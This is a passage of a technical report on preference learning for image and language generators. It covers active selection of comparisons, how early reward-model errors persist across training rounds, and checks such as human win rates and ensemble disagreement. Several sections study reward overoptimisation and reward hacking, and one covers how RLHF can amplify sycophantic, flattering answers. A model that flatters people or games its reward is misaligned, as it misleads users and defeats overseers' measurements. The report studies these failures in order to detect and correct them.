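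Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, study a problem close to the illustrator's. They show a user four pictures at a time and assume that taste is a weighted sum of features from CLIP, a network that turns text and images into lists of numbers. Before any answers arrive, they treat all four pictures as equally likely to win. The information in a question is then

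¼ Σ φ(xₖ)φ(xₖ)ᵀ − φ̄φ̄ᵀ

where φ̄ is the average of the four feature vectors. This is their covariance, so a good question shows four dissimilar pictures that differ in ways earlier questions didn't cover. The program optimises the prompts that produce the pictures, with the aim of predicting rewards accurately on a chosen set of scenes.

GPT-4.1-mini simulated the user's choices for ten styles, including watercolour and film noir. A model trained on answers to the designed questions predicted about 60% of held-out choices, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy barely improved as the number of training choices rose from 60 to 300. Random questions did worse when there were fewer choices, so the design helps most at the start, when the illustrator has made the fewest choices.

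Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026) did train generators in *ActiveDPO*. They applied the design formula to DPO by using the gradient of the implicit reward in place of φ, so a pair scores highly if it would change the generator's weights in a direction that earlier labels didn't cover. In each round they generated 3,000 pairs and labelled 50. Across three language models and two tasks, summarisation and long answers to questions, their rule produced higher average rewards than random selection, though for Llama 2 on summaries the methods ended up close together. A reward model trained on human choices supplied both the labels and the final scores.

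A second experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests why they use the generator's own gradients. They trained two copies of Gemma on different examples, then gave both the same three preference datasets. One dataset produced the best win rate for one copy and the worst for the other, so the most useful comparisons depend on what the generator has already learned.

### Evidence for random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier active rule for online DPO. The rule first picks the prompts on which the generator's answers are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned four models of up to seven billion parameters, using judges that ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to GPT-5. The active rule gave no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training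 took about 20 times as long.

Active selection did help prevent collapse in one small model, Gemma-2B. When the model trained on harmlessness, random selection lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The random runs varied so much (standard deviations of 16 and 14 points) that a few collapsed runs probably account for the average drops. With DeBERTa as the judge, models could win more than 90% of comparisons while losing over ten points of benchmark accuracy, so the win rate alone would not have revealed the loss.

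Melikidze and colleagues compared more rules by collecting answers from 30 language models in 12 families, letting each rule pick one pair per prompt, and using a language model as the judge. They trained a reward model and, separately, a DPO generator on the resulting labels. The table shows the generator's gain over the starting model on four benchmarks and the reward model's gain on one. They treat differences below 0.008 for the generator and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

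| Selection rule | Generator | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax (disagreement) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS (large gap) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB (large gap) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always one large and one small Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, the large-gap rules trained better generators than random selection did with 60,000. Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on both measures. It found good answers, as intended, but paired them with each other, so the labels gave the generator little difference to learn from.

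### Why the results conflict

A comparison can be good for measuring a reward and poor for training a generator. If q is the true chance that a person prefers A to B and p is the chance implied by the generator, the average DPO update from one label is

(q − p) × β × ∇[log π(A) − log π(B)]

At the start, the generator equals the reference model, so p is ½ for every pair. A near-tie with q = 0.52 then gives an average push of 0.02, while the noise in a single label has a standard deviation of 0.5. It would take about 600 labels for the standard error to fall to the size of the push. With q = 0.95, the average push is 0.45 and the noise is 0.22, so the push exceeds its standard error after one label. But the near-tie has the higher Fisher information, at 0.25 compared with 0.05 for the lopsided pair. This difference would explain why near-ties helped Zhao and Jun fit a reward model while large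 gaps helped Melikidze and colleagues train a generator.

The Qwen row in the table supports this distinction. Always pairing the same large and small models gave the best generator and the worst reward model from the same labels. But when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related algorithms, IPO and SimPO, the Qwen pairs lost much of their advantage and random pairs did well, though only with large datasets.

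Oh and colleagues also chose outputs with large gaps but gained nothing. One likely reason is that they measured the gap with the generator's own implicit reward. If the generator already predicts the winner correctly and by a wide margin, p is close to q and training on the label hardly changes the generator. Lin and colleagues tested the same rule and give this explanation for its poor results in later rounds. They suggest that it did better early on because the reward estimates were still wrong, so large predicted gaps exposed mistakes. That can't apply to the first batch, when every implicit reward is zero. Melikidze and colleagues avoided the problem by predicting gaps with a separate ensemble and training the generator afterwards from its starting point.

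The candidate answers also differed. Thirty models of different sizes produce answers that vary widely in quality, but answers from a single generator may not. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers from the current generator are already so informative that selection adds little. However, choosing by disagreement among answers from the current generator did help in the DeepMind experiment, which used a separate reward model. Oh and colleagues' rule did not estimate epistemic uncertainty. Unpredictable answers show that the generator can produce many different responses, not that the reward model's estimates of their quality are uncertain. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against that rule than against ensembles or optimal design.

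The experiments isolate only some of these differences. Melikidze and colleagues held the prompts, candidates and judge fixed while changing the rule, and measured both uses of the labels. Oh and colleagues varied the judge and the base model. Neither study kept the rule fixed while replacing a varied pool with answers from one generator, or kept the pool fixed while improving the uncertainty estimates. Models supplied the labels in both studies and in *ActiveDPO*, so the earlier caution about simulated raters applies here.

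### Choosing prompts

A developer can also choose which prompts to ask about. If every picture for "a fox in snow" comes out equally glossy, the generator can't learn anything about loose lines from any pair, whichever rule picks it. One measure of a prompt's usefulness is its preference variance, which is the variance of the predicted choice probability over random pairs of its outputs. For four equally glossy pictures, it is zero. For two loose pictures with a reward of 1 and two glossy ones with a reward of 0, four of the six pairs have a probability of 73% or 27% and the other two have 50%, so the variance is 0.036. Several methods instead measure usefulness by the variance of the rewards.

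Measuring either variance requires generating the outputs first, which takes a lot of computation for images. *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) instead predicts a prompt's usefulness from its text. After each training step, the program divides the size of the gradient from each prompt's images by the batch median and takes the logarithm. A simple regression on CLIP text features then predicts this value for all 50,000 prompts in the pool. The program accepts prompts at random, with a higher probability for those with higher predictions. This keeps the batch varied, whereas always taking the highest predictions concentrated training on far fewer prompts.

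With Stable Diffusion 1.5, eight prompts per step and 24 pictures per prompt, SPROUT reached uniform sampling's best GenEval score in 44% of the steps. GenEval uses an object detector to check that a picture contains the requested objects, colours and positions. The gain also held on four reward models that the researchers had not used in training. Predicting reward variance instead of gradient size gave about two-thirds of the improvement across the learning curve, but with only three runs per method, the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. With 16 prompts per step, or with 200 steps instead of 100, the confidence interval for SPROUT's gain on GenEval included zero.

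Hu and colleagues used software to score every picture, so they measured a reduction in image generation, not in human labels. A person judging all 24 pictures would also benefit from fewer steps. But a misclick can also produce a large gradient, so the program might favour prompts that people answer carelessly.

### When the reward model is wrong

A rule that relies on the reward model's estimates can skip the outputs that would correct them. Suppose the illustrator would love picture D, but the model scores it at 0 ± 0.4 because it resembles pictures she rejected for a reason that doesn't apply to D. In the model's draws, D beats A about four times in a million, so Thompson sampling will almost never show it to her. The disagreement rule picks B–C and may not pick D until labels have reduced the uncertainty about B. If all the ensemble's members share the mistake, it may never pick D.

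The large-gap rule shows her A and D first. She picks D, which the model gave a 12% chance of being picked, and the next fit raises D's score. But if she preferred C, the rule would leave it out, because C is at neither end of the ranking. Random sampling includes each picture in half of the pairs.

ADPO adds a risk because it labels a pair itself when it is confident. If it confidently underrates D, it will train on its own mistaken label without asking her. Optimal design depends less on the scores, since it selects pairs with feature differences that earlier comparisons didn't cover. It can still only cover qualities that the features represent.

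### Which rule to use

The following recommendations are an inference from these studies, since no experiment has compared the rules in all of these situations.

- To learn one person's taste from a few hundred clicks, use optimal design for the first questions, when the estimated rewards mean little, and then Zhao and Jun's width-minus-gap rule.
- If a separate reward model retrains alongside the generator and each prompt has many candidate outputs, pick the pair with the greatest disagreement, provided the ensemble's members can really differ.
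- To build a dataset for DPO from varied candidates, pick large gaps predicted by a separate reward model.
- For online DPO on answers from one strong generator, start with random pairs. Try active selection if training repeatedly collapses.
- If people use the outputs while they compare them, so that a bad pair has a cost of its own, consider Thompson sampling.

Some comparisons should be random whichever rule a developer chooses, because they can reveal mistakes that don't show up in the reward model's own estimates. With 600 clicks, the illustrator might use 60 for designed questions, 420 for the width-minus-gap rule and 120 for random pairs spread over the whole run.

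## How an early reward error steers later training

A mistake in the first reward model can do more harm than the same mistake in a later one. As in the earlier two-picture example, an output that the reward model wrongly scores low becomes rare, so people have few chances to show that the score was wrong.

### Sources of early error

The simplest source of early reward error is a shortage of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a six-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated rater, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models on different numbers of these labels, then optimised a language model against them. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more labels gave a higher true reward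 and less overoptimisation. Training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference, but four times as many labels helped substantially.

The figure of 2,000 is not a general minimum, since Christiano and colleagues needed only 900 to train a backflip. A reward model that only has to recognise one illustrator's style also has less to learn than one that must judge answers to all kinds of instructions. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer labels, and warned that this might be an artefact of their set-up. They collected no new labels during training, so their experiment shows how bad a first reward model can be but not how long its mistakes last.

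With few labels, the generator also has less to gain from moving far from the reference model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among outputs, K is the KL divergence from the reference model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, the logarithm is 3.7 for 20 comparisons and 7.1 for 600. After 20 comparisons, increasing the divergence beyond 3.7 can't raise the limit, but it gives the generator more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter simulated rater and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. The theory assumes that the pairs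 are chosen without knowledge of the rewards, which is true in the first round of a sequential procedure but not in later ones.

A reward model also has to score outputs unlike any that people have compared. Suppose the pictures in the illustrator's first comparisons leave between 10% and 30% of the paper blank, and the emptier picture happens to lose more often. The reward model learns to subtract 0.4 for every ten percentage points of blank paper. Within the range it was fitted on, this penalty changes a score by at most 0.8. A brush drawing that leaves 70% of the paper blank gains 1 for its loose lines but loses 2 for the extra blank paper, so it scores −1 relative to an ordinary picture that leaves 20% blank, even though the illustrator might like it best of all.

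### Length, jargon and flattery

Reward models can also learn shortcuts, which are features that correlate with people's choices in the training data but are not the reason for them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five of these in language model answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature. It then rewrote the result without the exaggeration, so that both versions would show any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and four public reward models scored both versions.

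On average, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges on 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they differed on more than half. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People chose the lists about as often, so the choices differed on only 12.6% of those pairs. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did. Language models acting as judges chose them in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

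Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, the annotators had slightly favoured it, choosing it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having the exaggerated feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. So the reward models favoured features that people, on average, mildly disliked. With only 100 questions per feature, each percentage has a standard error of up to five points, and some of the disagreement must come from noise in the human votes.

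More labels of the same kind won't remove a shortcut, because the reward model needs comparisons in which the better answer has less of the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs by exaggerating the feature in answers that people had rejected. This cut the average disagreement to 32.5%, with the largest drops for vagueness and jargon, but slightly increased disagreement for lists and flattery. The method also requires the developer to know which shortcut to look for. According to Lambert, habits of length and formatting are easier to detect and reduce than flattery, which reflects what people tend to like.

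### Three channels

An early error can affect later rounds in three ways:

- Through the data: the reward model changes which outputs the generator produces, and so which outputs people compare.
- Through the generator's weights: training that starts from the last generator, or penalises distance from it, carries over the effects of earlier rewards.
- Through the reward model's weights: a reward model that is adjusted rather than refitted from scratch carries over what it learned from the earliest labels.

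A developer can stop errors from spreading through the last two channels by restarting both models each round, though this takes more computing. Errors can still spread through the data, because a new reward model can't learn about outputs that nobody compared.

### How a good picture disappears

Suppose the generator draws three kinds of picture for one prompt, A, B and C, where C is the brush drawing on mostly blank paper. The reward model scores A and B correctly and gives C a score of −1. The KL weight β is 0.5.

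| Picture | Reference probability | True reward | Learned score | Probability after training on the learned score | Probability after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, glossy | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| B, loose | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| C, brush drawing | 0.01 | 3 | −1 | 0.0009 | 0.72 |

If the illustrator starts with 20 random pairs, she sees 40 pictures, and the chance that none of them is C is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. So in about two out of three runs, the reward model estimates C's score only from other pictures.

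Before training, she would have to look at 50 pairs on average to find one containing C. After training on the mistaken score, she would have to look at about 580 on average, or 29 rounds of 20. If she uses the rest of her 600 clicks on pictures from this generator, she has only a 63% chance of seeing C. Meanwhile, the generator seems to be doing well, because the share of loose pictures has risen from 9% to 42%.

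The first comparison involving C is hard to get, but it would do a lot to correct the mistake. If the developer treats C's score as −1 with a standard deviation of 2, and the illustrator picks C over a glossy picture, the best estimate of C's score rises to 0.5 and the expected wait for the next pair containing C falls to about 29.

An exploration bonus that adds 2 to C's score raises its probability to 0.045 and cuts the wait for it to appear to about 11 pairs. The bonus helps even though C's total is still 2 below its true reward. But the program would give a similar bonus to other unfamiliar pictures, including ones she would dislike, and would use some of her clicks on those. In *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, the greedy loop did worse than a single round of labelling. The lack of a bonus may be one reason, although the greedy loop also lacked a penalty.

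Filtering out answers before anyone sees them can make the problem worse. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduce MPG-DPO, an algorithm that scores answers on several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and infers from a user's past choices which trade-offs they accept. It drops answers that these trade-offs appear to rule out, and discards as noise any new choice that contradicts all of the trade-offs by more than a set margin. If the user's early choices were unrepresentative, the algorithm could therefore hide a good answer and then ignore a choice in its favour.

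MPG-DPO outperformed its competitors with the same number of queries, so the filter is useful on average. Its theorem shows that the share of queries spent on inferior answers goes to zero. But answers count as inferior by the trade-offs the algorithm has inferred, not by the user's judgment, so the theorem does not rule out this failure.

### Overrated and underrated outputs

The loop arguably corrects its own mistakes. When the reward model overrates an output, the generator produces more of it, so people soon see it and reject it. Suppose the illustrator dislikes C, with a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores it 3. C then makes up 72% of the generator's output. About eight of the next 20 random pairs include C and another kind of picture. She rejects C in most of them, and the next refit lowers its score.

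When the reward model instead underrates C at −1, the expected number of such comparisons in 20 pairs is 0.03. On-policy sampling therefore collects more than 200 times as much direct evidence about C when the reward model overrates it as when it underrates it.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general version of this asymmetry for estimating averages. Suppose the illustrator tests two prompts, each of which produces a good picture half the time. She tries each once, then retries whichever did better, or the first if they tied. In two of the four equally likely outcomes, the first prompt succeeds and is retried, and its observed success rate averages 75%. If both prompts fail, the first is retried and averages 25%. If only the second succeeds, the first isn't retried and stays at 0%. Across the four outcomes, the first prompt's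 observed rate averages 44%, below its true rate of 50%. The estimate is too low because a lucky first result leads to another try, which tends to bring the estimate down, while an unlucky one can end the testing before the estimate recovers.

The theorem covers any procedure that meets two conditions: other things being equal, a higher average never makes an option less likely to be chosen, and the results of an option that isn't chosen don't affect the choice among the others. Both a greedy rule and a rule with an exploration bonus meet these conditions, but the bias does less harm with the bonus. In a simulation with three options, the greedy rule's estimate for the best option stayed too low throughout 500 rounds. With the bonus, this bias soon disappeared. The estimates for the two worse options remained too low, but that does little harm because nobody needs to choose them.

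Nie and colleagues treat each option separately, whereas a reward model shares features between outputs, so comparisons of other pictures can correct the score of an underrated picture that never appears. If later comparisons show that the illustrator doesn't mind a little blank paper, the reward model drops that penalty, C's score rises from −1 to 1, and the wait falls to about 11 pairs. How often this happens depends on how well the new labels generalise. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose reward models were trained on successive batches of preference data. Each batch improved predictions for that batch but did little to improve predictions for earlier ones.

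Later comparisons can also fail to correct overrated outputs. If C came to make up 99% of the illustrator's pictures, an average of only 0.4 pairs in every 20 would compare it with anything else. She would mostly be choosing between two brush drawings, and since comparisons measure only differences, her choices couldn't show that she dislikes both. People also won't correct a social bias that they share.

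### Why a low average error is not enough

Before the generator is trained, the reward model in the example looks accurate. It is wrong only about C, by 4, and C makes up 1% of the reference model's output, so the average error is 0.04. But training on the learned rewards gives the generator an average reward of 0.43, instead of the 2.28 it would get from training on the true rewards.

An error of 0.04 on every output would hardly matter, because at β = 0.5 it could change the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by a factor of at most exp(0.08/0.5), or about 1.17. The average error doesn't distinguish a small error on every output from a large error on the one output that matters.

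A short derivation shows which errors matter. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one. Measure each generator's value by its average true reward less the KL penalty, and let the best generator be the one that maximises this value. Then

value lost ≤ (average of r − r̂ over the best generator's outputs) + (average of r̂ − r over the trained generator's outputs)

The trained generator maximises the objective under the learned reward r̂, so the best generator under the true reward r can't score higher on that objective. Replacing r̂ with r changes each generator's score by the average of r − r̂ over its own outputs. The best generator's lead under r is therefore at most its own average minus the trained generator's average, which are the two terms in the bound.

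In the example, the best generator would draw C 72% of the time. The reward model underrates C by 4, so it underrates the best generator's outputs by 2.9 on average. It overrates the trained generator's outputs by almost zero on average. On-policy labels measure only this overrating, because they come from the trained generator, so a developer who checked the reward model on them would conclude that it was excellent. Nobody can check the underrating by sampling from the best generator, because the training is meant to find that generator.

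This also explains when a developer should be optimistic about uncertain outputs. A bonus as large as SEIKO's theorem requires prevents any loss from underrating. It increases overrating, but the next labels can correct that. If no more labels are coming, overrating is the greater danger, so it makes sense to subtract the uncertainty instead. Aouad and colleagues mention an earlier theoretical result for rewards that are weighted sums of features, which shows that a generator trained on the ordinary maximum-likelihood reward can fail, but one trained on a pessimistic version of that reward succeeds if the comparisons have enough coverage.

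Rare high scores can affect training more than the average score does, even when that average seems reassuring. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training makes a trait more common exactly when the average of exp(r̂/β) is higher among outputs with the trait than among those without it.

Suppose 10% of answers are flattering and the rest score 0. Of the flattering answers, 95% score −1 and 5% score 4. Their average is −0.75, so the reward model seems to discourage flattery. Training with a strong KL penalty (β = 2) reduces the share of flattering answers to 9.5%. But with a weaker penalty (β = 0.5), the few high scores dominate and the share rises to 94%. A short trial run with a strong penalty could therefore show flattery falling when a longer run would increase it.

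Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, also warn that average scores miss errors among the highest-scoring outputs, so they compare the full distributions of learned and true rewards. In their experiments, the gap between these distributions widened again when a generator moved far from the reference model, even in later rounds, when the average scores had come closer together.

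### How fast a first-round reward fades from the generator

SEIKO penalizes departures from the reference model with weight β and from the previous round's generator with weight γ. The exact solution under these two penalties also shows how long a first-round reward continues to affect the generator. The fading rates below are this report's own derivation from that solution.

Let λ = γ/(β + γ), and write r̂ᵢ for the reward in round i, including any bonus. Dividing the solution by p₀(x) and taking logarithms gives, apart from a constant,

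log[pᵢ(x)/p₀(x)] = r̂ᵢ(x)/(β + γ) + λ × log[pᵢ₋₁(x)/p₀(x)]

The same equation holds for round i − 1, and so on back to the start. Substituting each into the next gives

log[pᵢ(x)/p₀(x)] = [r̂ᵢ(x) + λ r̂ᵢ₋₁(x) + λ² r̂ᵢ₋₂(x) + … + λⁱ⁻¹ r̂₁(x)] / (β + γ)

The first reward's weight is therefore λⁱ⁻¹ times that of the newest reward. If β is zero, λ is 1 and this ratio stays at 1. If γ grows as β × (i − 1), as in SEIKO's theorem, the first reward has the 1/i share mentioned earlier.

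The table gives the figures for round 10. The last column shows how the ratio of C's probability to A's would change if the reward model underrated C by 4 in the first round and was right in the other nine.

| Penalties | First reward's weight relative to the tenth | First reward's share of the total weight | Ratio of C to A, compared with no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, γ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
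| β = 0.5, γ = 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99% |
| β = 0.5, γ = 4.5 | 39% | 5.9% | 73% |
| β = 0.5, γ growing from 0 to 4.5 | 100% | 10% | 45% |
| β = 0, γ = 0.5 | 100% | 10% | 0.03% |

The generator would recover even from the state in the last row. Without a penalty that keeps it close to the reference model, each correct round multiplies the ratio of C to A by exp(6), or about 400. Two correct rounds after the mistake would bring C to 86% of the output. In theory, carrying the generator forward does little lasting damage once the reward model is right.

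If the reward model keeps underrating C, the choice of penalty matters much more. With only the reference penalty, C's probability stays at 0.0009 in every round. With only the previous-round penalty, each round lowers it further, and after two rounds the expected wait for a pair containing C is about 16,000 comparisons. The DeepMind algorithm uses a moving anchor, so it also lacks a fixed reference penalty.

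The exact solution also assumes that training can raise the probability of any output, however rare. Real training algorithms learn mostly from outputs the generator samples, so if an output's probability has fallen close to zero, they may never raise it.

Wolf and colleagues give the best experimental evidence of how an early reward error steers later training. They ran four rounds of labelling and training on a language model with 410 million parameters. In each round, a simulated rater with seven billion parameters labelled answers to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a new reward model from the same starting point. Some runs restarted the language model from the reference model each round, while others continued from the previous round's model.

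The runs that restarted improved every round. Those that continued overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the generator's answers. They also tried starting each round partway between the last starting point and the trained generator. This improved results on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. The KL penalty was only 0.0001, so overoptimisation was probably more severe than it would be with a stronger penalty.

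Because the researchers refitted the reward model from scratch, its old weights can't have caused the failure. But a generator whose outputs vary little produces less informative comparisons, so the two kinds of run differed in their data as well as in the generator's weights. Giving both kinds of run the same comparisons would separate the two effects.

A stronger reference penalty may limit the damage without improving the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and didn't raise the true reward at a given distance from the reference model. PPO, the algorithm they used, also discourages large changes from a recent generator. They observed that this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the reference penalty, but did not know why. They warned that their findings on the penalty could depend heavily on the training settings.

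### Early data in the reward model's own weights

Refitting the reward model from scratch gives every comparison the same weight. Once there are 200 labels, the illustrator's first 20 make up a tenth of the data. A reward model that is only adjusted as labels arrive may depend more on the early ones, because they shape the features it uses and later training may change those features too little. Zhou and Biyik's filter and DeepMind's online algorithm both adjust their reward models without refitting them.

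Researchers in reinforcement learning call a related problem primacy bias. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. One of its experiments shows that training a program too heavily on its first experiences can ruin the rest of its learning. In another, an affected program collected data that were good enough to learn from but couldn't make use of them, which shows that a network's weights can preserve an early problem even when the data are adequate.

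The programs in those experiments were learning to act, not to predict preferences. *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* (2023) studies a closer case, in which programs learn a model of their environment and train on its predictions, much as a generator trains on a reward model's predictions. It proposes resetting the environment model so that it fits recent data better.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, looked for primacy bias in image generation. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with fixed reward functions, such as a predictor of aesthetic ratings. During training, a second, small network called the critic learned to estimate rewards for unfinished pictures. To measure overoptimisation, they checked whether pictures that scored higher on the training reward also scored well on reward models not used in training.

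Zhang and colleagues then reset parts of the critic at intervals. Resetting its active neurons, those that respond to inputs, reduced overoptimisation. Resetting its dormant neurons, which barely respond, made overoptimisation worse, and resetting all the neurons did so by less. They conclude that the primacy bias lies in the active neurons and that the dormant ones protect against overoptimisation. Their method also worked better than a KL penalty in this test.

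The result supports resetting part of the critic in that algorithm, but it is weak evidence about early reward errors. Training used fixed reward functions and no new labels, so there was no early reward model that could be wrong. The researchers inferred primacy bias from the effect of the resets and did not vary the early training data. Resetting every neuron did not help, which suggests that early overfitting is not the whole explanation.

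According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have since moved away from early overfitting as an explanation and toward measurable changes inside the network, in which neurons stop responding, weights grow large, or features become nearly redundant. A reward model could therefore become harder to correct after many small updates even if its first labels were perfectly representative. Refitting from scratch would address both early overfitting and these network changes, so it wouldn't show which was responsible.

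### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have changed only the first reward model and then followed the effect through later rounds of preference training. Gao and colleagues instead varied the number of labels, which they collected only once. Wolf and colleagues varied the generator's starting point and the reuse of labels and reward models. Zhou and Biyik removed the initial set of labelled comparisons, and their filter still predicted preferences better than the alternatives. But they did not introduce an error into the early reward model, and they tested how well the filter learned rewards, not how those rewards affected a generator.

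A direct test could use a simulated rater to compare two runs, where only one run's first batch includes a few examples of a rare but highly rewarded kind of output. From the second round on, both runs would follow the same procedure with the same number of labels. The difference in true reward after each round would show how long the early gap mattered. Repeating the test with and without restarting the generator, and with and without refitting the reward model from scratch, would show how much each model's weights prolong the effect. Any difference that remained when both models restarted every round would have to come from the data.

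## Finding and correcting reward errors during a run

The only direct evidence of a reward error is a choice that the reward model predicted badly. Comparisons from the training data make a poor test, and so do pairs that an active rule picked, because those pairs are not typical of what the generator produces. A developer therefore needs a small set of random comparisons in every round to test the model, and can add them to the training data afterward.

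### Fresh comparisons on current outputs

The first check is whether people prefer the generator's new outputs to its old ones. For each prompt, a person sees one output from the current generator and one from the reference model, in random order, and picks the better one. The current generator's share of wins is its human win rate.

With 100 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 points. A generator that wins 55 times out of 100 may not have improved at all. For an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs

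n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / 0.05² ≈ 780

comparisons. Larger improvements need far fewer, about 190 for a true win rate of 60% and about 50 for 70%. Changes between rounds are harder to measure because both win rates are uncertain, and detecting a five-point fall takes nearly 1,600 comparisons in each round.

The illustrator has only 600 clicks in total. If she uses 60 of her 120 random comparisons for this check, she will know the win rate to within about 13 points, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline.

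This check catches overrated outputs well, but it can miss almost all underrated ones, as can any labels on current outputs. In the earlier example, training cut the share of brush drawings from 1% to 0.09%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the illustrator would have to look at about 3,300 pictures from the trained generator, but only 300 from the reference model. Some of the labeled outputs must therefore come from the reference model or another broad source, such as a different image generator or a collection of real drawings. Each of her 60 comparisons includes a picture from the reference model, which gives her a 45% chance of seeing at least one brush drawing.

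The program can generate pictures faster than she can judge them, so it can also generate 1,000 reference pictures, score them all and show her the lowest-scoring ones. In the example, the bottom ten or so would all be brush drawings. Some of the pictures she sees should still be random, because in practice many low-scoring pictures really are bad, and a picture that the reward model underrates only slightly would score somewhere in the middle.

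### Calibration by round

Before each refit, the developer records the reward model's predictions for the new random comparisons and then compares them with the choices people made. The simplest test compares the total number of correct predictions with the number implied by the model's probabilities. If the probabilities imply 80 correct predictions out of 100 and the model gets 65, the shortfall is 15, with a standard error of about 4. Sorting the predictions into bins takes more data, because with 100 comparisons in five equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of about 0.07 by chance.

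This check catches scores that are too far apart on current outputs. An error that grows from round to round suggests the generator is moving away from the outputs used to train the reward model. The developer should calculate the error separately for pairs from the current generator and the reference model, since a good result on the first can hide a bad one on the second. The check still misses errors on outputs in neither set.

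### Learned reward against human win rate

The next check compares the learned reward with the human win rate. The invented figures below describe a studio that trains a picture-book generator against one fixed reward model. At each of five checkpoints, the studio collects 100 human comparisons between the generator and the reference model. The predicted win rate is the average Bradley–Terry probability over the same pairs.

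| Checkpoint (invented run) | Learned reward above reference | Predicted win rate | Human win rate | Pictures with an animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59% | 58% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 69% | 66% | 35% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 77% | 71% | 50% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 85% | 64% | 75% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 90% | 52% | 95% |

The fall in the human win rate from 71% to 64% between the third and fourth checkpoints is only about one standard error, so the studio could easily dismiss it as noise. But the win rate at the fourth checkpoint is 21 points below the prediction, which is more than four standard errors. Comparing the win rate with the prediction reveals the problem one checkpoint earlier than comparing it with previous win rates.

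An average win rate can hide a rare but very bad output, and it does not show whether the generator could have done better. Its accuracy also depends on the judge. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) evaluated the same generators with two models, one trained on the same preference data as the reward models and the other a general language model that was not. Evaluation with the second model showed more overoptimisation, with win rates falling as generators moved away from the reference model. A studio that replaces people with a model for this check should choose one trained on different data from the reward model.

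### Ensemble disagreement

Measuring disagreement between reward models requires no labels, so a program can do it at every step. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five base models that differed only in their pretraining seed, which sets the random starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models with different base models scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as the generator trained. Rising disagreement is thus a warning that the generator has reached outputs on which the labels no longer determine the score.

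Low disagreement does not show that the scores are right. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Each member's score is the output's true quality plus that member's error. Adding any amount h(x) to the true quality of each output x and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Finding an error that all members share takes outside evidence, such as fresh human comparisons.

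If the outside evidence comes from a single stronger model, that model's noise looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside checks, preferably of different kinds, whose mistakes are independent.

### Output diversity

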